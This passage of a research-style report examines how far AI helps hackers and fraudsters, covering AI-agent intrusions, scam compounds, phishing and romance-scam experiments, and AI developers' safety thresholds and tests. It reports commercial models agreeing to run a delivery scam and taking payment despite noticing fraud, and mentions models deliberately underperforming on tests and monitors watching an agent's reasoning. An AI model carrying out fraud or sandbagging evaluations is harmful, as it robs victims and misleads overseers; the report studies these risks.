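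Skilled users got more help with concealment than the novices did. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, reworked it. The group's members already knew that detection was the problem. The novices seem not to have thought about detection, in which case even an agent that was very good at hiding its user would have done little for them.

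BabidiGhost also depended on the company that provided his agent's AI model, and the agent stopped on 14 November when that company revoked his access. A provider can't do this to someone who runs a downloaded model on his own computer. In July 2026, ThreatDown found more than 6,000 openly published models whose makers advertised them as having no safeguards, and counted over 22 million downloads in 30 days. Most of the people downloading them presumably aren't criminals, and many of the models may be too weak for this kind of work.

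It is less clear whether the intruders made money. Investigators had not confirmed that the novice made any from his 14 breaches, according to Rankiteo's *OpenAI and Anthropic*, although OALABS found him looking into Bitcoin theft and the trade in access to hacked networks. Reuters could not establish how much data the October intruder took. Two of the best-known victims played down the damage. Deere, which makes farm machinery, said it saw no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information, and SharkNinja said the affected site held only product support material. Fagerland thought the intruder wanted lasting access to shops and payment systems to make money later.

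Other criminals already had a way of making money. Anthropic banned several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays. One of them broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same suspect also collected login credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Others stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology company and put material on a public website to press for a ransom. These people knew what to steal and how to threaten its owner, and one was building an online shop for stolen card details.

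There are also signs that AI-assisted attackers can take money directly. India's cybersecurity agency has warned of attacks that abused normal business procedures to trigger unauthorised payments (The Hacker News, *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms*, 2026). Lack of profit therefore seems to restrict newcomers most, because they have neither the contacts nor the methods to turn stolen data into money. Even when newcomers make no money, their victims have to repair the damage, and someone else may eventually buy the data.

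### Which intrusions come to light?

OALABS, NorForge and SOCRadar could describe their cases in such detail only because the hackers had exposed their own records. Panwar, of the security company CloudSEK, describes another Chinese-speaking criminal with a fleet of AI agents, whom the company found the same way, through a home folder left open to the internet. Hackers who protect their files are much less likely to appear in such reports, so these cases probably exaggerate how often concealment fails, and perhaps also how many of the people using agents are novices.

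Even a detailed reconstruction may cover only part of what an operator did. SOCRadar's first report on BabidiGhost described attacks on about 50 targets in nine days. A week later, the company's *BabidiGhost Metabase Takeovers* (2026) used evidence from a second server to show that his agent had taken over 1,093 servers in four weeks.

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is an online database meant to list every published case since 2023 in which attackers used AI or credibly seem to have used it. It had 289 cases by 17 November 2026. For each case, it records whether AI only assisted a person or did some of the attack itself.

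| Year | Reported attacks | AI did attack work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

The database counts reports, as its compilers stress, and factors other than crime can affect that count. More companies are looking for AI in attacks, and those that sell security products benefit from finding it. The evidence is also uneven. The database lists AI use as confirmed in 146 of the 289 cases, but only 57 have reports from two or more independent publishers.

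The shares may be misleading too. In 2024 a security company could make news by catching a criminal who had used ChatGPT to write a program. By 2026 such cases were routine, so many probably went unreported, which would raise the agents' share of reported cases. But that can't easily explain the rise from zero to 79. An attack carried out by an AI would have been big news in 2024, so there were probably few, if any. AI-run attacks have almost certainly become more common, but these figures don't show how common they are or what share of all hacking they represent.

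Another approach is to count the software flaws that attackers exploit, whether or not anyone knows that AI was involved. The share of known flaws that attackers exploit would be a poor substitute, because if the number of known flaws doubled in a year and the share stayed the same, attackers would be exploiting twice as many flaws.

Even such a doubling wouldn't mean that AI had doubled the amount of hacking. Defenders also use AI to find flaws, and attackers don't need AI to exploit flaws that others have found. The count would also reflect little of what agents did in the cases above. BabidiGhost's agent robbed the insurer through a flaw that had been public since 2023. An agent that uses one old flaw against a thousand organisations causes a great deal of harm without adding to the number of exploited flaws.

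### Why did the forums look so quiet?

The forum studies found that people were curious about AI and saved some time with it, but that beginners got very little out of it. These studies and the intrusion reports can both be right, because they mostly describe different periods and different ways of using AI. Hughes and colleagues' best evidence stops in December 2025, and much of it concerns people asking chatbots for programs they could not fix. Four of the five intrusions in the table came to light or took place in 2026, and in all five AI did at least part of the work. RAND's two studies suggest that the difference in how AI is used could alone matter a lot.

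The number of offenders and the number of victims can also change independently. Fourteen of Fagerland's control panels apparently served one operation, which broke into the sites of more than 100 companies. A few dozen people working like this could carry out thousands of intrusions and would hardly show up in a study of forum conversations. Hughes and colleagues were looking for a change in what ordinary cybercriminals could do, which would require thousands of people to become more capable.

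Hughes and colleagues' strongest argument was that useful tools soon go on sale. By the autumn of 2026 this had partly happened. Sysdig, a security company, had described what it considered the first documented extortion attack run from start to finish by an AI agent, and other companies predicted that criminals would soon be able to buy the same thing. ZeroFox (2026) checked the criminal markets and found sellers offering components for such attacks but not the finished product. The products customers bought in quantity were unrestricted chatbots and stolen access to mainstream models. In June, Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) had likewise found that criminals were using AI to speed up routine tasks and were less interested in fully autonomous hacking than people had expected.

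This fits the forum findings well but may not be true for much longer. ZeroFox thinks the gap between what agents can do and what criminals can buy is very likely closing. Some programs have also spread without being sold. Cairn, for example, is free, and its author says it was not designed for hacking. A market survey limited to paid products would miss it.

BabidiGhost's case is the best sign of what might come next. His agent was built with the tools of a skilled French-speaking group that SOCRadar had described in September. Two months later, he was using it to rob an insurer, although he could barely use a computer. Zeus and the booters spread in much the same way, from people who understood the technology to people who didn't. But BabidiGhost is only the second operator SOCRadar has seen using this agent, and the novice with 14 victims is the only other clear beginner among the five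 cases. These two cases prove that an agent can get a beginner through a real intrusion, but they are far too few to show that beginners in general can now do it, especially since those whose agents failed left nothing for investigators to find.

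## What limits fraudsters, and which of those limits does AI remove?

The novice who broke into 14 companies apparently didn't know how to turn stolen data into money. A fraudster's victims send him the money themselves, so he doesn't have to break in, but he first has to persuade them.

In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger befriends or courts the victim online for weeks or months, then talks them into investing in cryptocurrency on a fake platform. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the steps of the scam from interviews with five victims and 145 insiders of scam operations in Southeast Asia. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of whom the gangs had trafficked.

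| Stage | What it takes | AI use that insiders reported |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Huge numbers of first messages, and people to sort the replies | Varied greetings, in a few operations |
| Creating an identity | Accounts, photographs and a consistent life story | Altered faces on short video calls |
| Conversation over weeks | Constant attention, in the victim's language | Translating, polishing and drafting replies |
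| Taking the money | A fake platform and a skilled closer | None |
| Laundering | Bank accounts, go-betweens and chains of transfers | None |

Hardly any of this is secret. Workers with no experience could start quickly because the gangs gave them training and scripts to copy. One insider said a replica investment website cost a little over $200. A gang would therefore learn nothing new from an AI that explained the scheme. The hard parts are keeping up hours of conversation, writing in foreign languages, maintaining a believable identity, and receiving and hiding the money.

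### Conversation as a labour problem

These conversations take a lot of labour, and gangs force people to do it. According to UN News (2026), the gangs lure people abroad with offers of legitimate work, then detain them, beat them and make them commit fraud. The UN human rights office puts the number of victims at 300,000 or more, from 66 countries (JURIST's *UN calls human trafficking for cyber-scam operations a ‘wicked problem’*).

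In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found targets and talked to them. The other 13% managed the operation, took the money, laundered it and ran the technology. After winning a victim's trust, a worker had to hand the victim over to a senior specialist. The gangs also limited the time spent on conversation by dropping people who seemed poor, doubtful or slow to reply.

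These figures give a rough ceiling on what automating the conversation could achieve. If AI did all the work of the 87%, and the gang could retrain everyone to do the work of the 13%, the same 300 people could handle about 7.7 times as many victims (1 ÷ 0.13). A real gang would probably fall well short of that, because frightened recruits who can copy from a script don't have the skills of a closer. If the gang instead got rid of those workers and kept its specialists, it would save money but could steal little more than before, unless the specialists had time to spare.

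So far AI has mostly made the workers faster. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards said their operations used ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted in a victim's messages and got back a translation or a suggested reply, which let them write fluently in languages they didn't speak. AI may have removed the language limit more completely than any other. None of the insiders had seen AI run the whole conversation stage, and they said trafficked workers still cost less than the models.

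*Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026), an Associated Press investigation, describes one such worker, Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, who used software built on American AI models. According to records he smuggled out, he targeted some 50,000 people in a month. He chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift and had four days to make each one fall in love. At that pace he could have courted perhaps a thousand people in a month, so most of the 50,000 must have got very little of his attention. We can't tell from the records how many people he would have reached without the software.

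### What chatbots tell fraudsters

In AISI's fraud study, *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai and colleagues tested how much criminals could learn from a chatbot. They asked 14 models prepared sequences of twelve questions about romance scams, impersonating a chief executive, and identity theft. An AI grader scored the resulting 20,088 evaluations on two six-point scales.

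The information access scale measures how far an answer goes beyond what a web search would find. A level 2 answer is no better than basic search results, while a level 4 answer gives detailed guidance and helps with problems. The actionability scale measures how much of the work the answer has already done. Level 2 is generic advice, level 4 is material a fraudster could use immediately, and level 6 is a tool that does the job with hardly any human direction.

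On information access, 67.5% of answers scored 2 or lower. On actionability, 88.5% did. Only 7.5% and 5.6% respectively reached level 4.

A refusal scores 1, so a low score can mean either that the model lacked the information or that it refused to give it. Results from two models with their safety training removed help separate these explanations. Their answers reached level 4 on actionability 22.5% of the time, about four times the overall rate, but reached it on information access only 10.7% of the time. Without safety training, the models produced usable material much more often but offered only slightly more information. This would be expected if the methods are already widely known, although both models were fairly small and may have contained less information than the best ones.

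The comparison with web search is weak because nobody in the study searched the web. Experts judged what a search would have found. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, but even a repeat with the latest models would leave out the most labor-intensive part of a romance scam, which is talking to victims. The test measured information uplift and some help with ready-made materials. It could not show what an agent would add by holding hundreds of live conversations, because Mai and colleagues fixed their questions in advance and involved no victims.

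### Tailored emails for a few cents

Phishing messages trick people into following a harmful link or giving away a password. They don't require weeks of conversation, but researching and writing a message that fits its recipient takes time. Two experiments have tested whether AI can do that work.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent emails to 101 people, mostly from universities, who had joined a study and were expecting marketing messages. An AI tool looked up each target online, wrote a profile and composed an email. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), Czybik, Kouam and colleagues ran a similar test on about 7,700 people at one university, as part of its security training.

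| Type of email | Clicked, Heiding and colleagues | Clicked, Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing | 12% | About 4% |
| Tailored by a person | 54% | 24.2% |
| Tailored by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Cost of each AI email | About 4 cents | About 3 cents |

AI-tailored phishing worked much better than ordinary phishing in both studies, but it matched phishing by people only in the smaller one. That study had about 25 people in each group, so its 54% for AI has a margin of error of roughly 19 points. Its human experts also wrote a single email for their whole group, whereas Czybik's team wrote a separate one for each person. Czybik's team used small models that an attacker could run privately, which probably made its AI emails less effective. The 2026 journal version of the smaller study, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, reports on the same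 101 people, so it isn't a replication.

Even at a 10% click rate, AI can get more clicks than a person in the same time. Czybik's team spent nearly 12 hours writing 100 emails by hand and got 24 clicks. In that time, their automated system could write about 960 emails on one graphics processor and get about 96 clicks. This is volume uplift, because each automated email is less than half as likely to get a click as one tailored by a person.

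AI made little difference when the emails were generic. In a test by Czybik and colleagues, 3.7% of people clicked when a generic email was written by AI and 4.1% when it was written by a person. They also cite *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), a test on around 9,000 employees of a large university, in which AI-written emails that were not tailored to individuals did as well as human ones. At least for people who already wrote the language well, the main obstacle was apparently the time it took to research each recipient rather than producing fluent text.

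More research on a target doesn't always help, though. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) had 180 American workers rate AI-written phishing emails that contained increasing amounts of detail about their jobs. Each of three added layers made an email only 2.4 points out of 100 more convincing, and wrong or vague details made people suspicious. These workers knew the emails were fake. In Czybik's field test, the participants didn't know, and those with the most information about themselves online were the least likely to click.

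Most clicks also don't lead to losses. Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI can make phishing up to 50 times as profitable, and in their model the whole gain comes from saving time. In the model's middle case, each click has a 2.35% chance of bringing in $136, so an email that 54% of people click earns about $1.70 on average, whether a person or AI wrote it. A fraudster who writes two emails an hour by hand makes about $3.50 an hour, while one who spends a minute on each AI email makes about $100.

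But the 2.35% is a typical conversion rate for legitimate online marketing, which the researchers borrowed because no credible figure for crime existed. They also tried rates of 0.6% and 7.9%. At those rates, the 330 clicks on AI-tailored emails in Czybik's study would produce between two and 26 paying victims. The model also leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money, which may be most of the work.

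### A week with an AI friend

To run a romance scam, AI would have to keep someone's trust for longer than it takes to read an email. Gressel and colleagues tested whether it can. They told 22 volunteers that they would chat with two people for a week as part of a study of online relationships. One was actually an AI agent running on 2024 and early 2025 models, and the other was a university employee with six hours' training in scammers' tactics. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

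The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), while the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more and sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages. One said it was "almost addictive". When the researchers later revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly said which. The researchers attributed this to hindsight. It might also mean that people can recognise an AI once someone tells them to look for one, which would make warnings useful.

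A gap of six people is weak evidence, especially since the two partners recommended different apps, a productivity tool and a puzzle game. The study also required volunteers to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, whereas a real target can stop replying at any time. Installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over savings. University staff are probably also worse at this than someone who has done it for months under threat of violence. The trial still shows that even older models could keep up a false friendship for a week, which is the work that occupied most of the compound's staff.

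*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) tested whether commercial models will agree to do such work by having ten current models play an online seller who offers free furniture, collects a $70 delivery fee and never delivers. Eight played the part in almost every conversation, and Grok 4.7 always refused. Claude Opus 5.5 usually played along but agreed to let the buyer wait until delivery to pay, which defeats the scam. In 133 conversations, the model took the money even though it had identified a possible scam in its reasoning or messages.

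Of the 1,200 conversations, 61% ended in payment, at a cost of about 2.5 cents per payment. The same models also played the buyers, with instructions to want the furniture and be willing to pay for delivery, so the 61% isn't an estimate of how many people would pay. When buyers wanted to know who the seller was, they paid in only 21% of the conversations where the seller went ahead. Some sellers persuaded even these buyers by inventing an identity.

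The studies by Squire and by Mai and colleagues asked models to do different things, so their seemingly contradictory results can both be right. Models that give a would-be fraudster little useful advice may still carry out the fraud, because each message they write looks like ordinary selling. Messages that build a friendship are even harder to police. Gressel and colleagues tested three commercial content filters on 250 simulated romance-baiting dialogues, and none of the filters correctly identified any of them. One of the filters did catch nearly all of the simulated tax scams, which contain threats and demands.

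Squire's costs also raise doubts about the insiders' claim that trafficked workers are cheaper than AI. The claim may have been true in early 2025 but not by late 2026. But Squire's successful scams typically took three turns, while a romance scam takes weeks, during which the model has to keep track of everything the victim has said. A fair comparison would need the full cost of a romance scam that ends in payment, which neither study measured.

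### Faces and voices

Asking for a video call was one of the few ways an ordinary person could check a suspected scammer, and AI has weakened it. Scam operations sometimes had a suitable person stand in on the call, but by 2025 they routinely altered a worker's face instead. TRM Labs' *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026), a report by a cryptocurrency-tracing company, says that altered faces and cloned voices are increasingly replacing human stand-ins.

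We know much less about how many more people pay as a result. The evidence comes from insiders and security companies, and there are no public trials like those on email and chat. Researchers have built voice agents that can carry out common phone scams from start to finish, according to Squire, but that doesn't show what effect the agents have on victims.

The loss figures are no more helpful. TRM Labs says that by August 2026, reported losses from scams using faked faces or voices were already 263% higher than for all of 2025. The same report shows a 400-fold jump in losses from AI scams between the first and second quarters, but that jump reflects a very small starting total and one unusually large case, so such totals can be unreliable. Impersonation may matter most when one call can release a large payment, as when an employee believes the chief executive is giving the order. In a romance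 scam, a brief call only has to settle a doubt, because the scammer does the rest of the persuading by message.

### Getting the money out

The gangs still relied on people to take victims' money. Every insider Gressel and colleagues interviewed said that senior specialists handled this stage, because one mistake could waste weeks of work. The stage involves responding to a victim's hesitation as it happens, running the fake platform and moving the proceeds. An AI that can keep up a friendship could probably learn to do the persuading, but a gang has little reason to take the risk when the stage is short and employs few people.

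AI seems to add little to laundering itself. TRM Labs has not seen AI used to move ransom payments between cryptocurrency accounts, probably because ordinary software already automates this. The company says the bottleneck is converting cryptocurrency into ordinary money, for which criminals need money mules, who let others move stolen funds through their accounts, and accounts that pass identity checks. Some criminals sell AI-generated identity documents for opening such accounts, so AI is weakening this limit too. But a mule network also depends on trust, as dealings with Shover's fences did.

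In the intrusions, victims suffered even when the hacker earned nothing. In fraud, whether the victim loses money depends on when the scheme fails. If a bank refuses the transfer, or the fraudster has no account to receive it, the victim keeps the money, however convincing the conversation was. Trouble laundering the money afterwards hurts the criminal but doesn't help the victim unless the police recover the money.

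The need to launder money has not stopped the large gangs. Gressel and colleagues cite estimates that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years. As in hacking, this limit is probably much tighter for newcomers.

### Do more messages mean more losses?

If AI makes messages almost free, fraudsters will send more of them, but losses may not rise in proportion. If all 300,000 forced workers approached 50,000 people a month, as Koorimannil did, that would be 15 billion approaches a month, nearly two for every person on Earth. Long before reaching that number, they would be competing for the same victims, many of whom would have seen the trick before.

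Fraud was also enormous before 2024, when, according to Gressel and colleagues, AI became a standard tool in the compounds. The Pioneer's *Amrita university finds AI is accelerating online scams, trafficking networks* (2026) cites an estimate that scams cost people in East and Southeast Asia between $18 billion and $37 billion in 2023. Gangs could already reach many people by using cheap or unpaid labour.

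Losses have risen since then. Americans reported losing $5.8 billion to romance-baiting and similar investment scams in 2024 and $7.2 billion in 2025, a 24% increase, according to FBI figures quoted by TRM Labs. TRM Labs also says that the number of separate scams of this kind that it tracks grew by 164% in a year. Taken together, these figures would mean that the average scam takes less than half as much as before. This is only a hint of diminishing returns, because the figures don't cover the same scams or quite the same period, and TRM Labs may have found more scams by looking harder. Similarly, the number of active ransomware groups rose by 21% between 2024 and 2025, but total payments stayed flat or fell.

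None of these figures shows how much of the change AI caused. TRM Labs' own index of AI adoption rose from 28 to 54 out of 100 in two years, but it measures how widely criminals use AI and how advanced that use is, not how much they steal with it. Counting scam reports that mention AI isn't a good measure either, because about half of the increase in such reports since 2022 comes from people who used a chatbot to investigate a scam they had already encountered.

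As those people show, potential victims can use AI too, and they may grow more suspicious. But suspicion helps only if people direct it at the right messages. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), 70 participants rated AI-written phishing emails as less suspicious than real phishing emails and, on average, less suspicious than harmless ones. If people respond by distrusting everything, they will ignore some genuine messages and may still fall for the best fakes.

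Cheaper conversations also make more people worth defrauding. A gang that needs a worker for every conversation drops people who have little money or ask too many questions. If a conversation costs a few cents, the gang can keep talking to them, and even a $70 fraud can be worth repeating thousands of times. These extra victims would add less to total losses than the wealthy ones gangs already pursue, but many of them would be among the people least able to afford the loss.

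## What do AI developers and governments count as uplift?

Leading AI companies publish rules for when a model needs stronger safeguards. The rules set capability thresholds, which describe what a model could do, or help someone do, that would make it much more dangerous. None of the thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind is specifically about fraud, although ChatGPT was a standard tool in the scam compounds by 2024.

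Anthropic last updated its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in July, and Google DeepMind last updated its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, but OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach. At the same time, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sorts many of the same risks into tiers and explains how the company complies with new laws.

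| Threshold | Whose ability rises | Compared with | Kind of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known chemical or biological weapons | People with a basic technical background | Not stated | Significant help to make or obtain a weapon and use it |
| Anthropic: new chemical or biological weapons | A well-funded team with recent PhDs | The best AI of 2023 | Replacing scarce world-leading experts |
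| OpenAI: biological and chemical, High | People with a basic relevant background | The tools of 2021 | Enough assistance to create a known threat |
| OpenAI: biological and chemical, Critical | An expert, or the model alone | Not stated | Enabling a new threat, or doing all the laboratory work through connected equipment |
| OpenAI: cyber, High | Not stated | Existing bottlenecks | Automating whole attacks, or finding and exploiting useful flaws |
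| OpenAI: cyber, Critical | The model alone | Not stated | Exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or running new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
| Google DeepMind: CBRN | People with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Any help that adds severe expected harm |
| Google DeepMind: cyber | Not stated | No generative AI | Enough help with major attacks to add severe expected harm |

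The "novices" in the biological thresholds have some technical background. Anthropic gives the example of someone with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, who would have a similar background to the participants in Active Site's laboratory trial.

### Why the baseline has a date

OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021 so that it doesn't miss a large change that happens gradually. If each of ten successive models raised an attacker's chance of success by 15% over the one before, together they would quadruple it. A company that compared each model only with its predecessor, or with its rivals' latest products, might never find much uplift.

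A fixed date has the opposite fault, because help that an offender could already get from a free download counts as uplift from a new model. Google DeepMind measures capability against a world without generative AI, but when it decides whether to release a model, it also considers what other public models can do. If a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind considers the added risk of its own release to be low, which can help justify releasing a model that has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's policy also allows this argument, but if it plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and a separate trust must approve the company's risk report.

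### Advice in biology, automation in hacking

OpenAI's biological threshold concerns what a novice can make, but its *Frontier Governance Framework* illustrates the threshold with a model that provides information. The model's advice is much like an expert's and detailed enough for a non-specialist to troubleshoot successfully. This example assumes that good advice is enough, a view Brent and McKelvey also argue for. Active Site's participants had plenty of advice and mostly failed, although some of that advice was bad.

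For hacking, OpenAI's middle tier covers AI that removes the bottlenecks stopping small organisations from attacking on a larger scale. Removing those bottlenecks is mostly execution uplift. Explaining known attack methods belongs in the lowest tier, even when it gives an attacker real technical help. This division fits the results of RAND's two studies.

Google DeepMind's thresholds refer to expected harm and don't distinguish between advice and action. An AI that multiplied the number of attacks without making anyone more skilled could therefore count as providing uplift. But nobody can measure expected harm directly, so the company has to estimate it from a model of the whole crime.

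All three frameworks have gaps. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests and uses the results as indicators for chemical weapons too. If Danzig is right that recipes work better for chemistry than for biology, a model could be dangerous in chemistry before the biological tests revealed the danger. Anthropic's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons but not radiological or nuclear ones. OpenAI treats those as a subject for research, partly because governments keep much of the relevant information secret. OpenAI's description of the nuclear risk includes getting access to a weapon "while remaining undetected", which most uplift tests leave out.

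Anthropic has no threshold for hacking either, even though it has published some of the most detailed records of hackers using AI. It reserves this policy for catastrophes and relies on its usage rules for other misuse, including hacking.

### What the law adds, and where fraud fits

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework defines cyber risk as enabling large, sophisticated attacks, either by making it much easier for malicious people to start or by greatly increasing the damage they can do. Its definition of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk is similar and covers everything from designing a weapon to acquiring, distributing and using it. Both definitions are broad enough to include both information uplift and execution uplift.

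The document counts a harm as severe if, for example, a single incident kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion of losses. Fraud rarely meets that threshold. Losses would reach $1 billion only after more than 14 million of Squire's $70 delivery scams, which would hardly count as a single incident. The *Preparedness Framework* sets a higher threshold of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It also requires that older tools could not have caused the harm at that scale or cost. Even the estimated losses from all scams in East and Southeast Asia in 2023 would be too small to qualify, and criminals caused them mostly with cheap or forced labour.

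The nearest category is harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind has an exploratory threshold for models that can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. A model that kept up thousands of fake romances might conceivably reach it, but only if the total harm was severe enough. OpenAI's definition concentrates on elections and public opinion, and the company thinks monitoring models after release deals with manipulation better than testing them beforehand. OpenAI would classify extortion or theft that an AI committed on its own initiative as a loss of control. If a person told the AI to commit the same crime, it would not fall under any category unless it was also a major cyberattack or something similar.

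Other companies may treat fraud differently. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published frameworks. One of them, Meta, included widespread economic damage from large-scale scams among the outcomes its 2025 framework was meant to prevent. If a company has no such threshold, its rules for catastrophic risk give it no reason to measure how much AI helps fraudsters, though its usage rules may still forbid using AI for fraud.

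### Which tests support the conclusions?

Companies test for dangerous capabilities in four main ways. They give models written questions, ask experts to probe them, run trials with people, and let AI agents attempt whole tasks. Only the trials and the agent tasks show what a person or an AI can do with the knowledge.

In biology, even trials with human participants usually end with a written document. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025 using knowledge questions, long virology tasks, expert probing and a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. It concluded that it could not rule out dangerous uplift and added safeguards. Participants in the November 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5.2 also produced reports. Anthropic's thresholds concern making and using a weapon, so it is inferring whether people could do either from tests of information and planning.

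This is reasonable when a model does badly. A model that can't answer basic questions about a procedure can't coach a novice through it either. But a good score doesn't show that the novice would succeed. OpenAI acknowledges that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but can't establish that it has. Once a model passes such tests, the company has to find a harder one or assume the model has reached the threshold. Anthropic was cautious and treated Claude Opus 5.5 as able to help make known weapons. That was sensible, but it doesn't show that novices can now make weapons with Claude.

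Low test scores are reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. The biological and chemical part of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) includes a section on whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms on them. Google DeepMind's framework also calls for tests that give models suitable tools and computing power, because an attacker would probably provide them too.

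Hacking tests match their thresholds better, because an agent can carry out the attack in a simulated network. The first tests used short tasks, such as capture-the-flag challenges. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's scores on these challenges rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Such scores don't show that a model can carry out a whole attack. For example, Opus 4.6 solved all of RAND's challenges but never completed the attack on AISI's simulated company network.

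On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) bases this judgment on internal tests from the previous few days and on expert assessments, but gives no scores. It places the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High.

AISI's later results on the Zero Energy range support that distinction, since GPT-6 Astra broke in and GPT-5.6 Sol did not. The distinction is about whether a model can carry out an attack, and the range tests that ability. But success on one simulated network doesn't show that a model can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", as one version of the Critical threshold requires.

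The framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI tightened its security and paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. The effect of a threshold therefore depends partly on how the company interprets "cannot rule out".

### Looking for the expensive steps

In the Google DeepMind paper *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) try to identify which parts of an attack AI would make easier, because a score on a hacking test doesn't tell defenders what to protect. They distinguish three dangers. Capability uplift lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, throughput uplift makes attacks faster and more numerous, and autonomous systems create new risks by acting on their own.

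These categories don't correspond neatly to information and execution. Someone could gain capability either by learning a technique or by having an agent perform it. An agent that runs all night for a skilled hacker increases the hacker's throughput and also counts as an autonomous system.

The researchers selected seven representative attack sequences from over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. For each stage of an attack, they consider how much time, effort and specialist knowledge it takes, and how hard it is to repeat against many targets. Advice from AI mainly reduces the knowledge needed, whereas a good AI agent can also save time and effort and make the attack easier to repeat.

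AI speeds up an attack more when it helps with the most time-consuming stage. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack takes experts 100 hours, 60 of them spent finding a flaw. If AI eliminates 90% of the work at that stage, the attack takes 46 hours, and the experts can launch about 2.2 times as many in the same time. If finding the flaw took only five of the 100 hours, the same 90% saving would let them launch about 5% more. For a beginner who could never find a flaw alone, AI's help at that stage could make an attack possible.

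Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues built 50 new challenges around such stages and tried them on an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model that is now long out of date. It solved 12, including four of the 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. They judged it unable to carry out whole attacks or to give significant help with major ones. The test supports the first judgement fairly well. Its support for the second is weaker, because it measured whether the model could do the work itself. A model that can't complete a challenge alone might still give a person the information they need for the one step they're stuck on.

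The paper's most useful finding is that existing tests paid too little attention to avoiding detection and keeping access to a network. The hackers who left their control panels and order logs open to the internet suggest that concealment does hold some people back. But the researchers judged which attacks were likely mainly from the activity of known, government-linked groups. A stage that takes those groups a lot of effort may not be the one that stops a beginner, who might need help just to find the files he has stolen.

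Google has since applied the approach. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes how the company worked with experts to estimate the cost of each step in several major attacks and how much AI might reduce that cost. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also advises companies to look for bottlenecks where AI could help attackers.

### Should safeguards withhold answers or limit actions?

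When a chatbot refuses to answer a question, the user has to look for the information elsewhere. An agent can also refuse a task, but a long task consists of many small steps, most of which may look harmless. To stop criminal use, a company can restrict the agent's tools, check who holds the account, or watch for suspicious patterns across many requests.

Companies already have safeguards for both what models write and what they do. Anthropic (2026) describes a 2024 plan with four layers: vetting users who need looser restrictions, filtering questions and answers as they appear, analysing answers more thoroughly afterwards, and responding quickly when someone finds a way round the safeguards. These layers suit threats in which the model helps mainly through what it writes. To protect its own development work on Astra, OpenAI restricted access to networks and tools, and set up monitors that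 follow the model's reasoning and can have risky activity interrupted. Applying such controls to customers would be harder, because criminals and legitimate security testers ask agents for many of the same things.

Companies can avoid some of that difficulty by deciding who gets a model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* that Google gave a powerful new model to cyber defenders before anyone else. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon also describes a trusted-access programme and action against accounts that break the rules.

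Published refusal rates are little evidence of whether an AI agent would carry out a crime for a user. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model refuses almost all harmful requests in chat, even when users try to trick it. For agents, the card describes a test of whether hostile text planted in the material an agent works with can hijack it. That danger is important, but it differs from a criminal giving the agent orders.

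The university hacking contest, RAND's trial and complaints on cybercrime forums all suggest that refusals hinder beginners. Refusals are particularly valuable in biology because people still do most of the physical work, so AI can contribute little besides advice. Even if an offender could find the same facts elsewhere, he might not find anyone to diagnose his mistakes.

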